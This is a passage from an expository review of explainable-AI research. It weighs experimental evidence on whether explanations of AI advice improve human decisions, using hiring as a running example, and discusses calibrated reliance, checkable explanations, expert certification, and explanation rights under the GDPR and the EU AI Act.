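| Decisions the manager makes alone | 34 | 18 |
| Correct decisions among these (60%) | 20.4 | 10.8 |
| Correct decisions in total | 76.4 | 78.8 |
| Share of the system's errors rejected | 50% | 30% |

One evaluator could truthfully report that explanations improve decisions, and another that they make people miss errors. The system is right more often than the manager, so accepting more of its advice raises accuracy even if the manager judges that advice less carefully. Accepting all of it would raise accuracy further, to 80 correct decisions.

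The result also depends on how accurate the system is. If it were right about only 50 applicants and the acceptance rates stayed the same, explanations would reduce correct decisions from 59 to 56. When the system is right two-thirds of the time, explanations have no net effect on the number of correct decisions. Experimenters often use a less accurate AI than this so that participants see enough errors. An explanation that lowers accuracy in the laboratory could therefore still raise it at a company with a better system.

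Many researchers aim for *calibrated reliance*, which means following a system's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. By this standard, the explanations in the example do harm. The manager accepted right recommendations 20 percentage points more often than wrong ones without explanations, but only 15 points more often with them.

The usual reference for this problem is a 2021 study of human-AI teams by Bansal and colleagues. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports that, in that study, explanations made people agree with the AI more often, whether or not it was correct.

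Another well-known study tested whether explanations help when they openly reveal a fault. In it, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants diagnosed patients with respiratory failure. All received AI predictions for some patients, and half also saw heat maps of the parts of the chest X-ray that the AI relied on. Their accuracy without AI was about 73 per cent. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that a reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and by 4.4 with them.

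The researchers also trained models to be biased, including one that predicted pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Biased models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without heat maps and, according to the original paper in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, by 9.1 points with them. The difference between the two losses could easily be due to chance. The heat maps were faithful enough to expose the fault, since they correctly marked signs of age such as low bone density, which are irrelevant to pneumonia, yet most of the loss of accuracy remained.

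### What explanations add to AI advice

Comparing people who get AI advice with an explanation to people who get no help mostly measures the value of the advice. To isolate the effect of the explanation, an experiment needs a group that sees the advice alone. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 33 studies of classification tasks and made both comparisons. The differences between groups are given in standard deviations, a measure of how much individual scores vary.

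| Comparison | Participants | Average gain | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained advice against no help | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Explained advice against advice alone | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

If managers' accuracy has a standard deviation of ten percentage points, a gain of 0.09 raises accuracy by less than one point. The true gain may be smaller, because in studies with a low risk of bias it was 0.05, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. In studies with a high risk of bias, for instance because they did not explain how they assigned people to groups, it was 0.28.

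A small effect seems to be normal for the tasks that researchers have usually tested, rather than the result of large benefits in some studies offsetting large harms in others to give an average near zero. Haag emphasises that results varied, but most of the variation came from five unusual results. Without them the average was 0.10, and the remaining differences between studies were little larger than chance would produce.

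The type of explanation made no statistically significant difference. The gain was 0.11 with feature attributions, 0.07 with examples and −0.02 with counterfactuals. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes an experiment in which 118 non-experts each saw one of three kinds of explanation. Those who saw counterfactuals scored higher on understanding, trust and satisfaction than those who saw LIME or another attribution method. This does not contradict Haag, who counted only correct decisions and excluded experiments in which people predicted the model's output.

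The same review describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5 per cent of the time working alone, 87.7 per cent with the AI's prediction and 88.5 per cent when they also saw a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant.

A newer and much larger analysis seems more favourable to explanations. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and summarise 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, and by more in experiments where the AI gave explanations (*p* = 0.002). However, this compares different experiments, and those with explanations may also have had better AI or easier tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues call the analysis exploratory and did not correct for multiple comparisons. It is a reason to run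 more experiments on generative AI, but it doesn't overturn Haag's estimate, which comes from experiments that directly compared advice with and without explanations.

Vaccaro and colleagues also found that people working with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two did alone. This fits the hiring example, in which the manager with explanations makes 78.8 correct decisions and the system makes 80.

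### Explanations from language models

A language model can write a fluent argument for any answer, even a wrong one, and the argument may not describe how the model reached that answer. Palod and colleagues tested how well people judge answers when given such arguments. They gave 125 high-school graduates eight hard problems each in mathematics, physics and chemistry from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each problem came with a model's answer, which was wrong half the time. Participants knew enough to follow an explanation but mostly not enough to solve the problem. They earned a bonus for each correct judgement.

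One group saw only the answers. Other groups also saw the model's full reasoning trace (the text it generates before answering), a summary of the trace, an argument for the answer that was written afterwards, or arguments for and against the answer. The table gives the results. The acceptance rates for wrong answers can be calculated from the other two columns.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgements correct |
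|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Full reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only two-sided arguments help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures only partly support this. The full trace led to as many correct judgements as the two-sided argument, and it raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points but of wrong answers by only 2. The one-sided argument also raised acceptance of right answers more than acceptance of wrong ones.

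The group given the two-sided version accepted wrong answers least often, which matters most where missing an error has serious consequences. But each group had only 25 people and judged about 100 wrong answers in total, so a difference of six points could easily be due to chance.

Palod and colleagues also cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues on general-knowledge questions, in which explanations from a language model made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Providing sources reduced reliance on the wrong answers. *PaperTrail* (2026), a study of an interface that links a model's claims to evidence, reports the same result. It also describes other research in which removing the model's direct answer reduced overreliance, but often slowed people down and did not reliably improve their decisions about when to rely on the model.

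*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest positive result. In the experiment, 80 people each answered ten logic questions from the LSAT, the US law-school admission test, with help from an AI that was right about six of the ten. People who saw only the AI's answers got 48.5 per cent right. With an explanation from the language model, people got 72.5 per cent right, which was better than the AI alone. They got 55.5 per cent right with explanations by human experts and 47 per cent with the AI's probabilities for each option.

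These explanations improved calibrated reliance both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. People agreed with 89.2 per cent of its right answers, up from 62.5 per cent. When it was wrong, they found the correct answer in 47.5 per cent of cases, up from 27.5 per cent but still less than half.

In an experiment with 100 people solving visual puzzles, by contrast, seeing the AI's answer alone raised accuracy from 24.6 per cent to more than 50 per cent, and no kind of explanation added a significant further gain. People who read a language model's explanation recovered from only 16.2 per cent of the AI's errors, the lowest rate of any group, although the differences between groups fell just short of statistical significance.

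Cohen and colleagues attribute the contrast to the task. This is plausible, because a reader can check an argument about a written passage against the passage but may find a description of a visual pattern harder to check. However, ChatGPT-5 wrote the LSAT explanations and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote those for the puzzles, so better writing or reasoning could also account for some of the difference. The LSAT experiment had 20 people in each group, so its result needs repeating.

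Like Naveed and colleagues' explanations of fake reviews, the LSAT explanations could help people judge an answer without being faithful to the model.

An experiment on screening proposals is closer to hiring. Researchers from Harvard Business School, MIT and the University of Washington gave some evaluators a language model's recommendation to pass or reject each proposal, and others the recommendation with a written rationale. According to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, recommendations alone brought decisions closer to those of four human experts, but adding rationales did not help. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* reports that rationales made people especially likely to follow recommendations to reject, including wrong ones. In hiring, wrong rejections are hard to discover because the company never sees how a rejected applicant would have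 performed.

### Empty explanations and users' ratings

*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) used chess puzzles to test whether people value explanations simply because they are there, in which case empty explanations should please them as much as useful ones. Online workers practised on up to ten puzzles, in which a chess program recommended the best move after a mistake, and then tried up to five without its help. One group saw only the recommendations. Another also saw empty explanations, such as "This move is the most advantageous." A third saw useful explanations instead, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn," which names a tactic players can use again.

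People given useful explanations learned more. On the test puzzles, where faster solutions with fewer mistakes scored higher, they averaged 0.129, against 0.102 for people given empty explanations and 0.110 for people given none. Only the difference between useful and empty explanations was statistically significant. Yet the groups did not differ significantly in their satisfaction or in how they rated the program's power to explain.

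Shymanski and colleagues expected any coherent explanation to satisfy users more than none, and they still claim in their abstract to have shown this, but people who got no explanations were just as satisfied. One possible reason is that users were annoyed when the screen blurred briefly each time an explanation appeared. The experiment also can't show that empty and useful explanations are equally satisfying, because with about 30 survey responses in each group it could have missed a moderate difference.

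The surviving finding still matters because a researcher who had collected only ratings would have seen no reason to prefer the useful explanations. The researchers wrote both kinds of explanation, and both were about chess rather than how the program worked, so the experiment tests ratings as a measure of learning, not of understanding an AI. Shymanski and colleagues also cite a small 2019 study by Eiband and colleagues of a nutrition app, in which empty explanations raised perceived trust and understandability about as much as real ones.

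Experts' ratings of explanations have also failed to match their behaviour. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* asked 86 intensive care doctors to choose doses of two drugs for a series of patients. AI suggestions influenced their prescriptions, but adding simple feature attributions did not increase that influence. Doctors who said they found the explanations useful were no more likely to have changed their prescriptions because of them.

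Explanations can raise people's confidence without improving their accuracy. In a smaller puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues, 27 people answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation. The AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37.0 to 49.8 per cent, while their confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, fell slightly from 3.66 to 3.61. The explanation then raised their confidence to 3.81, but their accuracy was 48.8 per cent.

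But in the LSAT experiment, the explanations that people rated clearest and easiest to understand also helped them most. Ratings may be a better guide to how much an explanation helps when people can check the claims in it, though none of these experiments tested this directly.

Most of this evidence concerns satisfaction or confidence in an answer, and only indirectly shows that people overestimate how well they understand a system. Stumpf and colleagues recommend measuring perceived and actual understanding together and comparing them. For example, an experimenter could ask the hiring manager to predict ten of the system's recommendations and to say how many predictions will be right. A manager who expects nine and gets six has overestimated their understanding, and may rely on the system in cases they would otherwise have examined more closely.

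### Why the results conflict

Part of the conflict comes from what researchers measure. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit, but its experiment included only cases where the AI's advice was correct. Any explanation that makes people follow the advice more often would raise accuracy in such a test. In the hiring example, an experiment limited to the 80 correct recommendations would show a large improvement and miss the extra errors.

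Attributions and heat maps added little to the AI's advice even for the neurosurgeons, intensive care doctors and hospital clinicians, who knew their subjects well. Knowing medicine does not by itself tell a doctor what a highlighted rib implies about a model. Expertise may still affect which explanation works best. Palod and colleagues found that reasoning traces and summaries seemed most helpful to people who were familiar with a problem, while two-sided arguments seemed most helpful to people who doubted they could solve it.

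The task probably matters more, although no simple rule covers all the results. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes two experiments by Chen and colleagues in which non-experts classified people from tables of data or short biographies. Showing them similar past cases was the only kind of explanation that improved their accuracy in either experiment. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) re-analyses earlier experiments and finds that all three kinds of explanation tested helped people detect deceptive text. It also estimates that participants missed much of what they could have gained by using the information in the explanations perfectly.

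People may need practice to use that information. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined 74 studies from an earlier meta-analysis by Vaccaro's team. Only ten included conditions in which participants received the correct answer after each case. When people received explanations without this feedback, they and the AI together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. With both explanations and feedback, they did 0.30 standard deviations better, though the estimate was uncertain enough that there may have been no benefit.

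It makes sense that feedback would help, because a manager who reads "career gap: −7.5" fifty times without learning how the applicants turned out can't know whether that reason usually accompanies good recommendations or bad ones. But none of the 74 studies assigned feedback at random, and the result for explanations with feedback rests on only 24 of the 370 comparisons. Feedback is also not sufficient. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed participants the true prices of ten practice apartments, and visible weights still made them worse at correcting the model's mistake on the unusual apartment.

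Berger and colleagues add that people learn poorly from late or unreliable feedback, which is a serious obstacle in hiring. A company may need a year to find out whether a new employee is good at the job, and it never finds out how the applicants it rejected would have done. A manager who wrongly rejects applicants on the system's recommendation will therefore see no sign of the mistake, however clear the system's explanations are.

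## Trust, verification and the right to contest a decision

A wrongly rejected applicant has a strong reason to look for the mistake that the manager can't see. To contest the decision, the applicant has to know something about how the company reached it. The manager needs to know whether the system deserves trust and whether a particular recommendation is right. XAI researchers cite all of these needs as reasons to explain AI systems, but the needs require different knowledge, and people can meet some of them without understanding the system at all.

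### More trust and warranted trust

A company can make managers trust its ranking system more by improving the system or by making it look better, but only improving the system produces *warranted* trust. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* counts trust as warranted if it is caused by the system's actual trustworthiness for the task. A manager who trusts an accurate ranking because the screen looks professional is right only by luck, because their trust would not change if the supplier put a worse model behind the same screen.

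This suggests testing whether explanations help people tell good models from poor ones. Suppose a company tries an explanation tool on two models, one right 90 per cent of the time and the other 60 per cent, and managers rate their trust in each out of ten. If the tool raises both ratings from 5 to 8, the managers trust both models more but still cannot tell which is better. If it raises the better model's rating to 8 and lowers the other's to 3, average trust hardly changes, but the managers can now tell the models apart.

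Warranted trust concerns a system's general fitness for a task, whereas calibrated reliance, as researchers usually define it, depends on whether each recommendation turns out to be right. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, think this definition is a mistake. Two loan applications might be identical, and the system might predict that both borrowers will repay, but only one does. By the usual definition, a loan officer who accepted both predictions relied on the system appropriately once and inappropriately once, although nothing distinguished the two cases at the time. Fok and Weld would rather judge the officer's strategy, which is sound if the officer follows the system whenever it is more likely than the officer to be right.

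A good track record can justify that strategy without any understanding of how the system works. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* allows warranted trust to come either from examining a system's reasoning and finding it sound or from seeing how it performs in tests. Understanding matters more when past performance no longer reliably predicts future performance. A manager who knows that the model relies on CV layout, for example, has reason to doubt that last year's accuracy will hold.

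Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, argue that explanations can lead people to trust models that do not deserve it. They say many papers show a heat map that highlights what a person would have looked at, then invite the reader to conclude that the model is sound. They think this confuses explanation with justification. An explanation gives the actual reasons for a decision, while a justification gives good reasons, which may not be the actual ones. For example, "too little recent experience" might be a good reason to reject an applicant whom the model in fact rejected for the layout of their CV. Some methods called explainers have access only to the model's prediction, so they can only give justifications.

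Afroogh and colleagues report one such case in which large corporations let hiring algorithms run without human oversight because explanations suggested the algorithms were fair, and serious discrimination followed. They also describe a sepsis prediction model whose explanations encouraged doctors to rely on it, although it was picking up patterns in the hospital's workflow rather than signs of disease. They give few details of either case, so the cases are better as illustrations of the problem than as evidence of how common it is.

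Freiesleben and König want explanations to give people grounds for deciding whether to trust a model, and they cite Rudin's point that an interpretable model may well lead people to distrust it. They object to treating a rise in trust as success. Requiring explanations to be faithful doesn't fully answer this objection, because a company with several accurate explanations can still show the most flattering one. Freiesleben and König note that someone can manipulate a model so that LIME, or a method based on Shapley values, gives a misleading result, but that nobody can fool every method all the time. Someone who sees only one explanation, chosen by the company whose system it describes, therefore has rather weak grounds for trust.

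### Checking the answer

A manager who could check each recommendation would need to trust the system much less. Fok and Weld argue that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they make such checks possible. In their main example, a person has to say whether a maze can be solved, and an AI system answers "yes". Without an explanation, the person must either believe the system or solve the maze. If the system also draws its path, the person can check whether the path crosses a wall.

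Fok and Weld compare this to NP-complete problems in computer science, which probably take exponentially long to solve but whose solutions are quick to check. Even an inaccurate system can be useful when its answers are easy to check. Suppose a person labels images correctly 80 per cent of the time, and a system that chooses among 1,000 labels is right only 10 per cent of the time. If explanations let the person recognise every correct answer, the person can accept those and label the rest alone. The person will then be right in 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82 per cent of cases.

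The drawn path doesn't show how the system found it, but this doesn't matter for a single decision. An unfaithful explanation is enough if it lets the person check the answer, which they can do here if they understand mazes, even if they don't understand the system. On Speith and colleagues' account, someone who can check the path can assess an output, which is one of the abilities that make up understanding, but they may be unable to predict or explain anything else the system does.

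To support their theory, Fok and Weld classified 29 results from earlier experiments. In five, they judged that the explanations let people check the AI's answer, and in all five, people and AI together did better than either alone. In 21, the explanations did not let people do this, and the combination did not do better than both. In the other three, the combination beat both, but it also did so when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

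The pattern depends on Fok and Weld's own judgments about which explanations were checkable, and some of those judgments are debatable. For example, they classed written rationales for logical reasoning questions as uncheckable, but Cohen and colleagues later found that rationales for LSAT questions helped a great deal. A fairer test would have other people rate how checkable the explanations are before anyone knows the results.

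For most tasks that XAI researchers study, explanations help less with checking the answer than they do for mazes. In one of Fok and Weld's examples, a system wrongly labels a film review as positive and highlights a sentence that praises the special effects. That sentence is positive, but the user has to read the rest of the review to discover that the reviewer hated the film. Highlighting works well for the question of where Einstein was born, because one sentence from a trusted source answers it. An attribution can sometimes expose an absurd reason, such as a diagnosis of lung cancer based on a mark outside the lung. But the diagnosis might still be correct, so the doctor has to start again and saves no time.

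An explanation may also let a person check only part of an answer. Suppose the question is which of three exits is closest. Fok and Weld predict that drawing the shortest path to one exit would not help much, but that drawing the shortest path to all three would. The second prediction is less certain than it looks. Although a person can easily compare three lines, they can't easily tell whether the system has missed a shorter path to one of the exits, so they still have to trust it for the harder part of the problem.

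In hiring, a manager can check in seconds whether an applicant lacks a nursing licence that the job requires. No one can know when hiring which of two applicants will do the job better, and no explanation could settle it, because performance depends partly on chance. If Fok and Weld are right, explanations should help managers screen applicants for formal requirements but do little to help rank them.

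### Evidence for and against one's own idea

Miller (2023) argues in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* that the problem starts when the system makes a recommendation. Miller imagines two friends with excellent judgement, Bluster and Prudence. Bluster tells you what to do, confident or not, and then defends that advice. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you the evidence for and against it. Most XAI resembles Bluster. A manager who prefers a different candidate from the one the system recommends can read the reasons for the recommendation, but gets no help in assessing their own choice.

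In Miller's alternative, *evaluative AI*, the system may rule out unlikely options but need not recommend one. The person picks an option to examine, the system sets out the evidence for and against it, and the person repeats this for other options before deciding. In Miller's sketch of a tool for diagnosing skin lesions, the system narrows seven possible diagnoses to three. A doctor who selects basal cell carcinoma sees that the lesion's colour, scarring and position on the back support this diagnosis, while its asymmetry and itchiness count against it.

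The design follows research suggesting that experts often start with a hunch and then test it. Miller cites Rudolph's study of trainee anaesthetists, in which those who fixed on their first idea did poorly and those who kept an open mind about everything did little better. The trainees who did best jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it.

In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) built a version that uses the *weight of evidence*. In its usual form, the weight that a piece of evidence *e* gives to a hypothesis *h* is the logarithm of P(*e* | *h*) / P(*e* | not *h*), which compares how likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true with how likely it is if the hypothesis is false. Suppose the hypothesis is that an applicant would do well. If 30 per cent of employees who did well had managed a team before, against 10 per cent of the others, having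 managed a team has a weight of ln 3, about 1.1, in the applicant's favour. If 10 per cent of those who did well had a long career gap, against 20 per cent of the others, a gap has a weight of ln 0.5, about −0.7.

In Le and colleagues' experiments, people who received this kind of evidence made more accurate decisions and relied less on the AI than people who received either recommendations or explanations without recommendations. But they were also slightly more likely than people who received recommendations to go against the AI when it was right.

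This approach reduces how much the manager needs to understand about the system, because the manager judges the applicant rather than the system's verdict. But the weights still come from a model and its data. If earlier managers gave poor ratings to people who returned from long breaks, the −0.7 partly measures those managers' attitudes. Someone who does not know this will treat the number as a fact about the applicant. Miller's own criteria for good decision support include helping people understand how a tool works and when it fails, so the manager still needs some understanding of the system.

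Miller admits that people who ignore explanations may also ignore evidence, and that weighing evidence takes more effort. Miller therefore suggests the approach for infrequent decisions with fairly high stakes and enough time. A manager could use it to choose among five finalists, but could hardly use it to sort 2,000 applications. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, adds that decision makers may prefer an easy recommendation.

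### Leaving the checking to experts

Afroogh and colleagues would relieve end users of the job. They want specialists in each field to test AI systems against established knowledge and real outcomes, certify the ones that pass, and keep checking their output. Everyone else would rely on the certified output because they trust the specialists, just as patients take medicines without understanding pharmacology. Like London, who cited aspirin and lithium, they use a drug as an example. Clinical testing has shown that acetaminophen (paracetamol) works, although scientists still do not fully understand how.

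In practice this would mean standard tests for each field, panels of expert reviewers, records of performance under controlled conditions, and audit trails. Developers could still study how models work internally, but would no longer present the results to users as explanations. Afroogh and colleagues add that explanations of single models are a poor fit for newer systems in which several language models call tools and pass work to one another. They say a tamper-resistant log of what each model did would be more useful. This is a good point, though such a log is itself a kind of explanation, fairly similar to the traces that MYCIN showed to doctors.

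They also consider a compromise in which experts would check explanations as well as outputs. They reject it because an expert's approval of an unfaithful explanation would only create "expert-endorsed misinformation", and because they think XAI's foundations are faulty. The first reason applies only to unfaithful explanations. The second depends heavily on their paradoxes, which do not hold up. They give no good reason why a certifier should not use a well-tested explanation as one piece of evidence among several.

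Afroogh and colleagues acknowledge several risks. Experts have the biases of their disciplines, and certification could delay the use of good systems. Powerful interests could capture the process, and people without access to certified experts could lose out. Experts may also disagree on contentious subjects because their values differ. The authors propose to address these risks with diverse, transparent panels that members of the public can take part in.

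The comparison with medicines makes the plan look easier than it would be. A drug's molecule stays the same, but a company may retrain its hiring model every year, and each new version would need a new certificate. A drug trial gives the treatment to some patients at random and measures who recovers. A similar trial of a hiring model would be harder because employers do not agree on what a successful hire is, and they would have to hire some low-ranked applicants as an experiment to learn about the people they now reject. Applicants also usually can't refuse to be ranked, whereas a patient can refuse a medicine or stop taking it if it does not work.

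Afroogh and colleagues' "verification" also covers two different activities. Certifying a system means measuring how often it is right, which requires cases with known outcomes. Checking a single output means judging whether it is right, and experts face the same problem with this that Fok and Weld describe for everyone else. The clinicians misled by biased X-ray models were experts. In hiring, carefully checking every rejection would mean redoing the manager's work.

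Certifying a system's accuracy doesn't guarantee that people will use it, either. Afroogh and colleagues cite a system called Kuro, which was 90 per cent accurate but reached only 10 per cent user engagement because its designers had overlooked social factors. They use this case to argue against purely technical fixes to XAI, but certifying Kuro's accuracy would presumably not have helped much.

The plan has a bigger gap for the applicant. Buijsman's point about accurate models also applies to certified ones. The system may still be wrong about this person, and the certificate does not help them find out. Afroogh and colleagues list contesting incorrect decisions among the purposes of the explanations they criticise. In their replacement, however, they give the power to challenge outputs to qualified experts and do not say how a rejected applicant would start a challenge.

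### Reasons to object and ways to succeed

In 2017, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed counterfactual explanations for automated decisions, with three purposes: to help people understand a decision, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what to change to get a different result in future. Researchers call the last purpose *recourse*. Freiesleben and König use this list to show that the purposes of an explanation can conflict. For instance, a counterfactual meant for recourse should leave out age, even though age may be the best reason a person has to contest the decision. Someone who wants to understand the whole model will learn very little from a single counterfactual.

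The applicant with the fourteen-month gap has no recourse, but may have grounds to object if the gap was parental leave. Another applicant might score 43 and learn that a common safety certificate would have raised the score to 46, one point above the cut-off. This applicant has recourse but probably no grounds to object, since asking for the certificate is reasonable.

An applicant seeking recourse has to predict the output of the model the company will use next time. If the company retrains the model before then, the certificate may no longer be enough, so a promise to honour the old threshold would help more than a better explanation. An applicant who contests the decision has to assess the reasons for it, which requires some understanding of the model and of either the law or the company's own rules.

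A company could also choose a counterfactual that discourages objections. "With four more years of experience, you would have been shortlisted" may be true, but the applicant wouldn't learn from it that the career gap mattered. An explanation meant to support a challenge has to include the reasons the recipient might want to dispute, and the company may prefer not to draw attention to them.

### What the GDPR requires

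European Union law restricts the company's choice. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

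The regulation mentions a right to an explanation of such a decision only in recital 71. Recitals guide the interpretation of a law but do not create rights by themselves, so lawyers argued for years over whether the right existed. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the Court of Justice confirmed that it does.

The case began when a mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told the customer that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the score it disclosed suggested very good credit. A court in Vienna suspected that a different assessment had led to the refusal. Its expert thought the firm should disclose the customer's data, the formula, the value it gave to each factor and the intervals within which different data received the same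 value. The expert also wanted a list of other scores from the surrounding year, so that the customer could check whether the firm had told the truth.

The Court of Justice instead held that the customer was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles *actually applied* to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet that standard. The complexity of the system does not excuse the company from explaining it. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is very close to a counterfactual explanation.

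The ruling thus requires an explanation to be both faithful and intelligible, which Afroogh and colleagues consider impossible for complex models. "Equal weighting" was easy to understand, but if the firm actually assessed people differently, it had to explain the actual method. The Court had a fairly modest kind of understanding in mind. People must be able to tell which of their data the company used and understand the reasons well enough to respond to them. In Speith and colleagues' terms, they must be able to assess one decision. They do not need to predict other decisions or follow the calculation. Even so, the remark about four more years of experience would probably not be enough by itself, because the applicant could not tell from it that the company used the career gap.

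The Court did not say that people must receive enough information to verify the explanation themselves. But a national law can't rule out access in advance whenever a trade secret is involved, as Austria's did. If a company claims that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it has to show the material to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. The regulator or court can therefore check the explanation on the person's behalf. This resembles the expert verification that Afroogh and colleagues want, except that it supports the person's right to an explanation instead of replacing it.

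These rights apply only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The applicant who scored 38 and whose CV nobody read is probably protected, since recital 71 gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. In *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), the Court of Justice held that a score can itself count as the decision if the company that receives it draws strongly on it. But Article 22 may well not cover a shortlisted applicant whom the manager rejected after reading the CV and the score.

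### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers some of these mixed decisions. It places most of its duties on the makers and users of "high-risk" systems, which under Annex III include systems for recruitment. Article 13 of the 2024 text requires the provider of such a system to make it transparent enough for the deployer (the organisation that uses it) to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires that the people who oversee the system be able to understand its capacities and limitations, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output.

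Article 14 requires more understanding than any of the other rules. A manager who satisfies it can predict where the system is likely to fail, assess its recommendations and intervene. Experiments on reliance suggest that explanations alone will not give managers these abilities.

Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, a person affected by a decision that a deployer based on the output of most Annex III systems can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article applies only where EU law does not already provide this right. It can cover decisions in which a human took part, so it could help the shortlisted applicant whom the manager turned down. The applicant would learn how much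 the ranking counted and what the main reasons were, without needing to understand how the model computes a score.

Most of this does not yet apply. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through Regulation 2026/1744 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amendment moved the start of Articles 13 and 14 for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The delay covers AI used in employment, according to the National Law Review.

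| Rule | Who has to understand | What they need to be able to do | Position in December 2026, for recruitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | The person subject to a solely automated decision | Assess the reasons and contest the decision | Applies |
| AI Act, Article 13 | The deployer | Interpret the output and use it appropriately | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 14 | The people overseeing the system | Predict failures, assess outputs and override them | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
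| AI Act, Article 86 | The person affected by a decision based on the system's output | Know the system's role and the main reasons | In force since 2 August 2026, but with doubtful effect |

Article 86 is not among the listed exceptions to the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026, according to the amended timetable reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. The amended Article 111 also exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the high-risk rules start to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make such systems comply, but a private company that bought its ranking system in 2025 and left the design unchanged might never have to.

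A rejected applicant would therefore be unwise to rely on Article 86 for now. The GDPR is a firmer basis for a challenge, but it gives companies a reason to have someone approve every rejection, so that the decision no longer looks solely automated. The dispute may then depend on whether that person actually considered the application.

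## Explanations for finding faults in models and for studying them

Explanations for developers, auditors and scientists who study how models work can be long and technical, and these readers can often run an experiment to check whether an explanation holds. A rejected applicant who suspects a mistake can ask the company for its reasons and dispute them. The company's developer can test the suspicion directly by changing an input, removing a feature or retraining the model, and an auditor with enough access can do some of this too.

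### Two kinds of XAI

Biecek and Samek (2024) argue in *Explain to Question not to Justify* that XAI is in trouble because two kinds of work with different goals share one name. They call explanations that serve human values BLUE XAI, and explanations that question and test models RED XAI. The colours come from computer security, where a blue team defends a system and a red team attacks it to find its weaknesses.

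| | RED XAI | BLUE XAI |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes | Research, exploration, debugging | Responsibility, law, trust, ethics |
| Audience | Developers, AI researchers, other experts | Lay users, customers, patients |
| When people use it | Mostly during training | Mostly once the model is in use |
| What makes a good explanation | Faithful to the model and data, actionable | Simple and easy to understand |

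The applicant's counterfactual about the career gap belongs to BLUE XAI, and the developer's discovery that the model relies on CV layout belongs to RED XAI. Biecek and Samek accept that many applications mix the two. For example, an auditor who searches the hiring model for discrimination needs technical explanations but uses them on the applicants' behalf.

They think researchers neglect RED XAI, and they point to highly cited surveys from 2023, most of which discuss trust, fairness and users' rights. Those surveys are evidence of what survey writers emphasise, but the balance looks different at the main machine learning conferences. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 31 per cent of explainability papers dealt with the concepts models represent internally and 19 per cent with mechanistic interpretability, and both topics mainly interest specialists.

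Biecek and Samek also complain that reviewers often expect a new method to come with a user study, which makes it hard to publish advanced techniques for expert developers. If a developer uses a method to check a model before release, end users never see the explanations, so what they think of the explanations is irrelevant. A study can also give a false picture if it recruits the wrong people, such as inexperienced medical students to test a tool meant for expert radiologists. Biecek and Samek would judge a method by whether it brings a measurable benefit, which may be quite different for a patient, a radiologist and a developer.

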